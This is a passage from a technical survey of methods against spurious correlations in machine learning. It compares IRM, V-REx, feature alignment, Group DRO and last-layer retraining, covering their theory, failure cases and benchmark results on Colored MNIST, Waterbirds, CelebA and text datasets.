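Krueger and colleagues expect V-REx to do better than IRM when the mix of inputs also changes between environments. V-REx beat IRM in all three of their tests, which made the classes, the digits or the shades of color unbalanced. But both methods were hard to tune. In a random search over 340 settings under strong imbalance, IRM never did better than guessing, and V-REx did better than guessing in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three kinds of imbalance.

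V-REx has trouble when the amount of noise differs between environments. In the regression example, the loss of the invariant predictor is σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalizes the predictor that IRM should find. Krueger and colleagues confirm that V-REx performs poorly on tasks of this kind. They also prove that equal losses can identify the causes of the label when the noise is the same for all inputs. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, object that the variance penalty lacked theoretical support and propose a slightly different one.

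**Feature alignment** makes the representation follow the same distribution in every environment. It comes from domain adaptation, where the method can use unlabeled examples from the test environment (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022, *Domain Generalization*). Domain generalization has no such examples, so the method aligns the training environments with each other.

CORAL (short for correlation alignment) compares covariances, that is, how much each pair of features varies together. *Deep CORAL* (2016) applies it to the layers of a neural network. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives the penalty as

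(1/4d²) · ‖C_S − C_T‖²

where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the d features in the two environments, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of all squared differences between their entries. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) names the main limitation: two distributions can have equal covariances and still differ in other ways.

Domain-adversarial training, from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), can detect such differences. It adds a second classifier D that learns to identify the environment from the representation, while the representation learns to make this impossible:

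minimize over Φ and w, and maximize over D: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) − μ · L(D∘Φ)

Here L is the loss of the environment classifier and μ is a weight. A gradient reversal layer between Φ and D does this in a single training run. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative constant during backpropagation (*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, 2014).

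**Group distributionally robust optimization** (Group DRO) does not hold a relationship constant. It minimizes the largest of the group losses:

minimize over f: max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Minimizing the loss on the worst group guards against any change in the proportions of the groups, including a test set that consists only of that group. To train the network, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight. At each step they draw an example, increase its group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and update the network in proportion to the group's weight. They need group labels for the training data but not at test time.

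Group DRO does little for a network that fits all its training data, since every group's loss is then close to zero. On CelebA, it had the same worst-group accuracy as ERM, 41.1%, under standard training. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM 25.0%. In a broader search over settings, Group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Sampling all groups equally often reached 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8%, respectively.

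The color and shape predictors from Colored MNIST show how these objectives differ. The calculations assume classes of equal size and define variance as the mean squared deviation.

| Objective | Quantity compared | Color | Shape | Preferred predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | summed loss | 0.845 | 1.125 | color |
| IRMv1 | gradients | −0.087, +0.087 | 0, 0 | shape if λ > 19 |
| V-REx | losses | 0.336, 0.509 | 0.562, 0.562 | shape if β > 37 |
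| CORAL or domain-adversarial training | change in feature distribution | none | none | color |
| Group DRO over environments | worst loss | 0.509 | 0.562 | color |
| Group DRO over label–color groups | worst loss | 1.897 | 0.562 | shape |

Feature alignment doesn't detect the spurious correlation because half the digits are red in both training environments, and only the relation between color and label changes. Aligning the features separately within each class would reveal that change. Arjovsky and colleagues agree that this could in principle solve Colored MNIST, but say it would fail if the mix of digits also varied between environments.

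Alignment can also do harm when the proportions of the classes change. Suppose that half the examples are positive in one environment and 90% in another. If aligned features lead to positive predictions half the time in both, accuracy in the second environment cannot exceed 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 20%, which appears to be a slip.)

Group DRO's performance depends on how the groups are defined. When Krueger and colleagues used the two environments as groups, its accuracy was 88.9% in training and 22.3% at test. If the groups are defined by label and color, Group DRO has to do well on digits whose color suggests the wrong class, but someone must first know that color is the problem and label each digit's color.

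### IRM on three kinds of shortcut in text

Grunenwald and colleagues used the artificial correlations described earlier to test whether IRM works regardless of where a spurious correlation comes from. They used a frozen DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into a vector of 768 numbers, then trained a linear classifier on these vectors with either ERM or IRMv1. The two methods therefore differed only in their objective.

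The three tasks were to predict whether an Amazon book review was helpful, which of four topics an AG News article belonged to, and whether an IMDB plot description was of a thriller or a romance. The words inserted in the label-generated and common-cause versions were neutral, such as "moon" and "sun". In the selection version, the spurious feature was the star rating for book reviews and the length of the text for the other two datasets. In every version, the out-of-distribution test reversed the correlation completely.

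Each cell gives accuracy for ERM and then for IRM, averaged over three runs:

| Origin of the correlation | Test | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | out-of-distribution | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| | in-distribution | 81.4% → 75.8% | 81.0% → 76.9% | 81.2% → 79.0% |
| Common cause | out-of-distribution | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
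| | in-distribution | 86.9% → 83.3% | 86.2% → 74.5% | 74.0% → 71.8% |
| Selection | out-of-distribution | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |
| | in-distribution | 84.3% → 78.8% | 92.6% → 88.1% | 79.4% → 71.6% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points out of distribution. It lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points in distribution because it gave up a feature that still predicts the label there. A complete reversal of the correlation is the test most favorable to IRM, since every prediction based on the spurious feature is then wrong. The gains would be smaller if the correlation disappeared instead.

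Two details in the appendix weaken the result. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by comparing out-of-distribution accuracy, which nobody could measure before encountering the new environment, though the other values they tried mostly gave similar results. More seriously, the table they used to choose λ contradicts the common-cause results. ERM scores higher than IRM in it at every value of λ on all three datasets, although they write that IRM always did better. For AG News with 20% of labels flipped, ERM scores 81.4% and IRM 77.0%. The common-cause gains are therefore less certain than the others.

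In further experiments, even a small difference between the two environments in the strength of the correlation helped IRM, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. Flipping more of the training labels made the core features less informative and hurt ERM badly. With label-generated words in the Amazon reviews, ERM's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 6.1% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 25%, while IRM's stayed at about 67%.

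The IMDB result also depends on class proportions staying the same across environments. Genre shapes the text in this task rather than the reverse, so the best prediction for a given text changes with how common each genre is, even if thrillers and romances read the same everywhere. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced in all environments, so their success on IMDB does not extend to cases where class proportions shift.

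### Gender and actor names

Inserted words are artificial, so Grunenwald and colleagues also used Bias in Bios, a set of about 400,000 short biographies labeled with profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 0% at test time. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because otherwise the professional vocabulary would have predicted the labels so well that gender hardly mattered.

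Over ten pairs of professions, mean out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and every pair improved. The gain averaged 43.9 points for the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 26.9 points for the five least similar, where gender was less useful for ERM training. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly below chance. The correlation between gender and profession is real, but the researchers set its strength in each environment by resampling the data.

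ActorCorr is a harder case because its spurious feature has a meaning of its own. It consists of film reviews in which some actors' names were replaced so that Morgan Freeman mostly appears in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The names appeared in 5% of the training reviews and matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Grunenwald and colleagues tested each review unchanged, with the matching name, and with the misleading name. They measured reliance on the names as the drop in accuracy from the unchanged to the misleading version, averaged over positive and negative reviews.

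| Method | Overall test accuracy | Average drop | Drop, negative reviews | Drop, positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 points | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 points | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 points | 14.8 | −5.1 |

With λ = 10, IRM somewhat reduced reliance on the names. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. With λ = 100, the average drop nearly disappeared, but overall accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

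The classifier also still relied on the names, despite the small average drop. A misleading "Morgan Freeman" lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points. The strong penalty had reversed the classifier's response to "Adam Sandler" rather than removed it, so the name now made positive reviews easier to classify. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names may have unequal associations in the pretrained model, so a single penalty suppresses them at different rates. The best λ also depended on how common the names were. When they appeared in 25% of training reviews, λ = 50 raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and reduced the average drop from 29.1 to 11.5 points.

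In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues knew the spurious feature and built environments in which its strength differed. They note that in earlier work on sentence pairs, IRM had limited benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, and did better when researchers built them around a known bias. They did not compare IRM with Group DRO or other methods for correcting spurious correlations. They also caution that the original theory of IRM mainly concerns regression, and that freezing the language model left only a linear classifier to train. A network with many trainable parameters may satisfy the penalty and still fail in a new environment.

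## When invariance training fails

IRM can fail even when a spurious correlation varies between the training environments. A predictor that relies on spurious features may still satisfy IRM's invariance constraint, or the weaker version used in IRMv1. In other cases, the constraint rules out a predictor that uses only core features, or training never reaches the intended solution.

### Too few environments

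*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model in which the label generates both core and spurious features. Within each class, the core features have the same distribution in every environment, while the spurious features follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance can differ between environments. Apart from degenerate cases, if the input is a linear mixture of the two, IRM recovers the best core-only predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

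An invented example with two spurious features and two environments shows how invariance training can fail. Within each class, the features are independent with variance 1. For positive examples, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. Negative examples have the same means with the signs reversed. Each feature's mean changes between environments, but the sum of the two features has mean 3 for positive examples and variance 2 in both. The best weight on the sum is twice that mean divided by the variance, which is 3 in both environments.

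A classifier based on the sum of the two spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and is right 98% of the time in training, while one based on a core feature with mean 1 and variance 1 is right only 84% of the time. If the means of the spurious features change sign in a new environment, the accuracy of the first classifier falls to 2%. A third training environment in which both means are 2 would rule out the sum, because its best weight there is 4, which differs from its best weight in the other two environments.

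Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that a certain number of environments is enough for invariance training to work. Rosenfeld and colleagues lower that number and show that fewer environments are not enough. With ten core and ten spurious dimensions, their result requires 11 environments, while the earlier theorem requires more than 12. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

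Invariance training is more likely to work when there is only one shortcut. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two environments, although its features are not Gaussian. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove that, for inputs with finitely many possible values, almost any two environments reveal all the invariant predictors if the data distribution varies analytically with some parameter. Analytic variation roughly means that the distribution's behavior over a small range of the parameter determines its behavior everywhere. Without this condition, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough.

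For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant during training. They place a large ball around each cluster of spurious feature values in the training data. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only core features, and outside them it behaves exactly like ERM. In high dimensions, nearly all training examples lie inside the balls. With 400 spurious dimensions of variance 1 and a radius of 24.5, at most about four in a million lie outside, so the IRM penalty is tiny. But in a new environment, almost all examples can lie outside the balls. If the spurious correlation is also reversed strongly enough there, the error rate can exceed 97%.

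The theorem proves that this predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM has no real advantage over ERM, since ERM should also do well if the training environments cover the range of future ones. Colored MNIST lies between these two cases. Every combination of shape and color occurs in training, but the test proportions are far outside the training range. IRM still did far better than ERM on that test.

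### A check that accepts non-invariant predictors

IRMv1 replaces the full constraint with one average per environment. Kamath and colleagues show that this average can be zero for a predictor that is not invariant. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for color, and a label of +1 or −1. The shape bit disagrees with the label in 10% of examples in every environment. The color bit disagrees with it in 20% of examples in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test time. The loss is half the squared error.

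Consider predictors that output a when both bits are positive and b when only the shape bit is. Flipping both bits flips the sign of the output. If β is the share of examples in which color disagrees with the label, the average that IRMv1 checks is:

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² − (0.9 − β)a − (β − 0.1)b

This expression is linear in β, so if it is zero in two environments, it is zero in all of them. That requires either a = b or a + b = 1.25. The first case gives the predictor that always outputs zero and the shape-only predictor, a = b = 0.8. The second gives two more solutions, including a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which depends on color. This solution has a lower training loss than the shape-only predictor, so the relaxed constraint selects it:

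| Predictor | a | b | Loss, β = 20% | Loss, β = 25% | Test loss, β = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM constraint (shape only) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Relaxed constraint | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The color-dependent predictor satisfies the IRMv1 constraint because two errors cancel. In the 20% environment, the average label is 0.946 when both bits are positive, so an output of 0.956 is too high. When only the shape bit is positive, the average label is 0.385, so an output of 0.294 is too low. The full constraint applies to each case separately, but IRMv1 checks only the weighted sum of the errors.

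Adding environments helps only if it brings the average β in training to between about 29% and 71%. Increasing the penalty weight λ makes performance worse because the solution moves away from the ERM solution and relies more on color.

The damage in this example is limited because all three predictors follow the shape bit, so they assign the same class to every input and differ only in confidence. According to the same equations, the color-dependent solutions disappear once shape disagrees with the label in more than about 15% of examples, so the problem does not arise in the original Colored MNIST, where the rate is 25%.

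Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on colored digits, with 100 randomly chosen settings for each method. With 10% label noise, the theory predicts a higher test loss for IRMv1 than for ERM, but the two losses were about the same. IRMv1's failure was clearer in networks that processed shape and color separately. With the original 25% noise, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the run with the lowest training objective had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had used test accuracy to choose IRM's settings.

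Even the full constraint can lead to the wrong choice. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two cues each take the value −1, 0 or 1, and for each cue, the average label given its value is 0.3 times that value in every environment. Both cues are therefore invariant, but no invariant predictor can use them together. The first cue is 0, and so uninformative, in a third of examples in every environment. The second is 0 in a fraction 1/3 + 2θ of examples, where θ varies by environment.

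Predicting from the first cue gives a loss of 0.47, and predicting from the second gives 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects the second cue. But at θ = 0.3, this cue is uninformative in 93% of examples, and its loss of 0.497 is barely lower than the 0.5 from always outputting zero. The same could happen with a bird's bill that is visible in most training photographs but hidden in most test photographs. Requiring the representation and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment would favor the first cue, but no predictor can meet this requirement when class proportions change.

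### Core features that determine the label

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) argues that in most datasets with human labels, the core features contain all the information about the label. Colored MNIST is an exception because its flipped labels make color informative even when the shape is known. The paper cites earlier experiments in which IRM beat ERM by about 50 points on the original Colored MNIST, but did no better than ERM on a version where color gave no information about the label beyond what shape gave.

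In the simplest example, a core feature with values 0 and 1 always equals the label, and a spurious feature usually does. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the core feature and w₂ to the spurious one, and predicts a positive label when the weighted sum exceeds (w₁ + w₂)/2. Every classifier with w₁ > |w₂| has zero error in every training environment. If the loss counts errors, all of these classifiers satisfy the IRM constraint, however many environments there are.

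With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, for instance, the threshold is 0.75. A negative example whose spurious feature is 1 scores 0.5, so the classifier correctly labels it negative. If the spurious feature is 2 in a new environment, the example scores 1 and the classifier wrongly labels it positive.

Ahuja and colleagues extend this result to linear classification tasks whose core features separate the classes with a gap. ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of features in the new environment also occurred in training, and both fail if the spurious features can take new values. If the core features can take new values too, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, because several boundaries fit in the gap between the classes and the training data do not determine which one is right.

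Ahuja and colleagues address this by adding an information bottleneck, which favors low-entropy representations, those that carry as little information about the input as possible. In the simplest example, with a correlation of 90%, the core feature alone has an entropy of 0.69, while both features together have 1.02. The core feature is enough for perfect accuracy, so the bottleneck favors dropping the spurious one. In practice, they penalize the variance of the network's output, which resembles the spectral decoupling penalty on large outputs. In the example, gradient descent on a smooth loss would eventually find the core-only classifier without the penalty, but the penalty makes this much faster. By the time training with the penalty has reduced the spurious weight to 0.1% of the core weight, the spurious weight under ERM is still at least 9% of the core weight.

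A bottleneck alone can also favor the wrong feature. If the label depends on whether two core bits differ, the core features need two bits, while a spurious copy of the label needs only one. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the variance penalty with the IRMv1 penalty. The table shows error rates on two artificial linear tasks:

| Core features | Environments | ERM | IRM | ERM + bottleneck | IRM + bottleneck |
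|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain all information about the label | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Contain only part of it | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

In theory, the combined method works in both situations, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows which one applies. In their experiments, it solved the first task with three environments but did little better than IRM with six. They attribute a similar shortfall on COCO, a dataset of real images, to poor tuning.

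### Spurious features that reveal the environment

The IRM constraint compares labels across environments only among inputs with the same representation, so if the representation is different in every environment, there is nothing to compare. Suppose 90% of scans from one hospital show a disease and 10% of those from another do, and each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark on the images. A network that identifies the hospital from the mark is right 90% of the time and satisfies the constraint, but learns nothing useful for a third hospital.

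*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem on a variant of Colored MNIST with 25% label noise. Positive examples make up 90% of one training environment, where they are mostly green, and 10% of the other, where they are mostly blue. Negative examples are mostly red in both. In the test environment, half the examples are positive, and 80% of the positive examples are red. IRM's test accuracy dropped sharply when more than 75% of the training digits in each class had their usual color. Balancing the classes within each environment did not help.

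The dataset's design could explain the failure more simply. Once the classes are balanced, whether a digit is red has the same relation to the label in both training environments, so the IRM constraint does not rule out using this cue. When 90% of digits have their usual color, the cue predicts the label correctly for 92.5% of training digits but only 20% of test digits. IRM could therefore fail here even if its representations overlapped completely.

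Guo and colleagues add a second penalty to IRM that makes the representation follow the same distribution within each class in all environments, so that the representations from different environments overlap. They report a significant improvement over IRM alone. But "red or not red" also satisfies this condition, so it is unclear why the penalty helped.

### Changing class proportions

If the label causes the text or image, IRM may reject a core feature because the classes are more or less common in different environments. In an invented example, the word "murder" appears in 60% of thriller descriptions and 20% of romance descriptions everywhere. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a description containing the word is of a thriller is:

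P(thriller | word) = 0.6π / (0.6π + 0.2(1 − π))

Here π is the share of thrillers in the environment. The probability is 75% when the genres are equally common, 96% when 90% of the films are thrillers, and 25% when 10% are, so no single prediction for this word is best in all three environments. The same argument applies to photographs if the class determines what they look like.

When the text causes the label instead, as with ratings of a review's helpfulness, changing the mix of texts does not change the best prediction for each text. Grunenwald and colleagues describe two complications that arise when a hidden cause affects both the features and the label. If its effect on the label varies between environments, IRM fails because no stable relation remains. If only how often the cause occurs varies, the best prediction from the visible features can still change, even though every causal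 relation is stable.

Resampling the training environments to the same class proportions removes the conflict between them but does not provide the right proportions for a new environment. With two classes, a change in proportions shifts the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount, so a single constant could correct the model if the new proportions were known.

### Problems during training

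A large network can bring the penalty close to zero without learning invariant features. With cross-entropy, IRMv1's penalty for each environment is the square of the average of f(x)·(p(x) − y) over its examples. If the network's logit for a positive example is 10, the predicted probability is 0.99995 and the example contributes only −0.00045 to that average. If every example contributed this amount, the penalty would add about 0.0002 per environment with λ = 1,000. A network that fits all its training data this confidently therefore has almost no loss or penalty, even if it memorized the examples. Grunenwald and colleagues largely avoided the problem because their linear classifier has too few weights to memorize their datasets.

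Training can also fail in the opposite way. A network that always outputs zero incurs no penalty, so a strong penalty can drive training to this useless solution. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports what appears to be such a collapse. On two variants of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a training and test loss of 0.69, the same as a predictor that gives each class a probability of one half. An augmented Lagrangian, an optimization method that adjusts the weight on a constraint during training, lowered the test loss to 0.47 on one variant but left it at 0.69 on the other. Some of IRM's reported failures may therefore be due to the optimizer rather than the objective.

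Sampling noise is another reason not to enforce the constraint exactly. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three two-bit environments in which exact IRM finds a useful invariant predictor. When they change the error rates of the two bits by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, the relaxed constraint selects the predictor that always outputs zero. λ therefore has to be finite and should grow with the amount of data, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. In one AG News experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues, raising λ from 100 to 125 reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2% when 20% of labels were flipped, but made almost no difference when 25% were flipped.

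The result also depends on what the network learned before the penalty took effect. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) found in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* that the test accuracy of IRM and similar methods on Colored MNIST depended heavily on how long they first trained the network with ERM. They argue that these penalties tend to be either too strong to optimize reliably or too weak to have the intended effect. They therefore train the network in several rounds, each time preventing it from reusing the features of earlier rounds. They then start invariance training from a network that contains all of these features, so if the core feature is among them, the penalty only has to help select it.

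### Repairs to the penalty and the constraint

Some repairs change the penalty. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, Lai and Wang (2024) interpret the penalty as a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. Researchers have long used total variation to remove noise from images while keeping sharp edges. Lai and Wang replace the average of the squared gradients with the square of the average gradient size. Gradients of 0 and 2 in two environments then give a penalty of 1 instead of 2, while gradients of 1 and 1 give 1 either way. The new version therefore penalizes a large gradient in a single environment less than the original does.

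Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, extend this version by learning λ during training. They make λ a function of the feature extractor's parameters and of a second set of parameters. Training adjusts the feature extractor to reduce the total loss and the second set to increase the penalty. They report better results than the earlier total-variation method in most of their tests.

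They also prove that the algorithm converges, but the proof uses steps whose lengths have a finite sum. Any such sequence converges, so the proof doesn't show that the algorithm reaches a good solution. Learning λ may reduce the need for tuning, but it doesn't help when a spurious predictor has zero gradient in every environment, as in the two-bit example, because the penalty is then zero whatever λ is.

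Another repair changes what has to stay constant. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, match the kind of invariance to the causal structure, as Veitch and colleagues did, but do not assume that the structure is known. They consider three conditions:

- If the label causes the input, the representation must have the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label. Changes in class proportions do not violate this condition.
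- If the input causes the label and a hidden variable affects the input features, the label must have the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same representation. IRM aims at a weaker form of this condition.
- If a hidden variable affects both the label and other features in the input, the representation must have the same distribution in every environment overall.

The method measures how far a representation violates each condition and gradually puts more weight on the condition that the representation can satisfy while still predicting the label. The prediction requirement is essential because a representation that is the same for every input would satisfy the first and third conditions.

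Behnam and Wang report that the method identified the correct structure in synthetic and partly synthetic data and beat methods with a fixed invariance on Colored MNIST. They also tested it on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, three image collections with several domains each. Their guarantees assume that one of the three structures is correct and that the training environments differ in the distribution of inputs, the distribution of inputs within each class, and the relation between label and input. The method therefore still depends on sufficiently varied environments.

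## Retraining the last layer on balanced data

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that ordinary training (ERM) usually produces good enough features, and that only the last layer's weighting of them needs correcting. Invariance training instead changes how the whole network learns, on the assumption that ERM produces the wrong features.

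### Evidence that the core features are there

An image classifier has two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers (2,048 in ResNet-50, the network used in most of these experiments), and the last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. The classifier's errors alone are not enough to determine which part caused them.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the label. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

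| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background could recognize the birds when the background was removed. The output for an ordinary image was close to the sum of the outputs for its bird alone and its background alone. The network therefore seems to process the bird and background almost separately and combine them only at the end, where a new last layer can reweight them.

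### Deep Feature Reweighting

The method that follows from this is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Run held-out images through the network, save their features, and rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Build a group-balanced set from the held-out data by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds, this leaves about 500 images.
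4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features, with an ℓ₁ penalty. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

With feature vectors zᵢ, labels yᵢ and penalty strength α, each fit solves

minimize over w and b: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·zᵢ + b, yᵢ) + α‖w‖₁

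The only setting to tune is α. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting the last layer on half of the held-out data and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the layer on all the held-out data.

The linear example from the discussion of gradient starvation shows why balancing works. In a balanced set, a spurious weight raises the margin of half the examples and lowers the margin of the other half by the same amount. Because the logistic loss is convex, the loss always rises more on the second half than it falls on the first. The best spurious weight is therefore zero, although the feature is still in the representation.

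The ℓ₁ penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%, probably because there are four times as many features as examples. On CelebA, averaging three fits instead of using one raised worst-group accuracy from 85% to 88.6%.

The balanced data should also be kept out of the network's initial training. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the training data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell to 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when they used the blond men only to refit the last layer. Memorization would explain this, because if a network has memorized its few minority examples, their features are a poor guide to those of new examples.

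The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) | 65.9% (82.8%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| DFR | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO on the image datasets and scores three points lower on MultiNLI. It needs no group labels for the training set, and refitting the last layer takes minutes. However, DFR fits that layer on the validation data, which Group DRO uses only to choose settings.

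### Whether robust training improves the features

Group DRO trains the whole network, so its success could come from better features or a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to separate the two in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks with ERM, Group DRO and two forms of reweighting, then fitted a new last layer to each network on the same balanced data. Any remaining difference in worst-group accuracy must come from the features.

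Retraining the last layer left very little difference between ERM and the robust training methods. On Waterbirds, ERM rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. DFR also did not improve the best Group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. The exception was a satellite-image dataset whose validation images were more recent than its training images, so refitting also adapted the network to newer data.

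Strong regularization, which Group DRO needs on Waterbirds and CelebA, seems to work the same way. Among networks trained on CelebA with different penalties on large weights, the one with no penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting the last layer and the highest afterwards. Similarly, stopping training early helped the original classifiers but made little difference to the features.

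This is good evidence against retraining a whole network with Group DRO when balanced data are available. The evidence does not extend to IRM, which was not among the four methods tested. The test also measures only what a linear classifier can extract, so it would miss a core feature that the network represents nonlinearly.

### How much pretraining contributes

Some of the core features in these experiments came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer on balanced data, without training the features on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9% when they trained the features too. For ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. That version of ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so Izmailov and colleagues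 advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

DFR performs poorly on Waterbirds without pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on the dataset's 4,800 images, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% with ERM and only 53.9% with DFR. Pretraining matters much less on CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images. The same experiment there gave 39.8% with ERM and 85.0% with DFR, so the network evidently learned most of what it needed from the biased data.

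The choice of pretrained network matters more than the choice between ERM and Group DRO. Izmailov and colleagues compared dozens of networks per image dataset and found that those with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting, except on chest X-rays. The best worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, using only ERM and a new last layer. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. These experiments date from 2022 and do not cover newer encoders. Much of the later work on spurious correlations also uses older networks. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses ResNet-50 and BERT, a language model from 2018.

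### Simple data balancing

An even simpler approach is to balance the training data and train the whole network as usual. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested subsampling, which deletes examples until the groups are equal in size, and reweighting, which draws from each group equally often. Both also work with classes instead of groups, which requires no knowledge of the spurious feature.

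They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method, including ERM, and selected the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows their results, together with those of automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a method described below:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Class reweighting | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% |
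| AFR | no | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

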